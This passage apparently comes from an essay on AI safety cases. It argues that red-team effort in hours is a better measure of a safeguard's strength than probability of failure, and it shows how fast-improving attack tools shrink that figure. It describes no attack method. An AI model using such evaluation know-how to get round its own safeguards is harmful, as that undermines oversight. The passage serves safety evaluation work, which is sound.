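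The better argument for measuring effort is that it is closer to what an attacker faces, even though it is no steadier over time than a probability of failure. An effort figure holds only for a particular date, level of attacker skill and set of tools, so a developer should state these with it, just as an engineer has to state the operational profile with a probability of failure on demand. The continuous testing that Clymer and colleagues propose would keep the figure current, provided that the red team has the newest attack tools each time. How often to test depends on how fast those tools improve. If they halved the hours needed every three months, 100 hours would shrink to about six within a year, and a developer who tested only once a year would by then be relying on a figure sixteen times too high.
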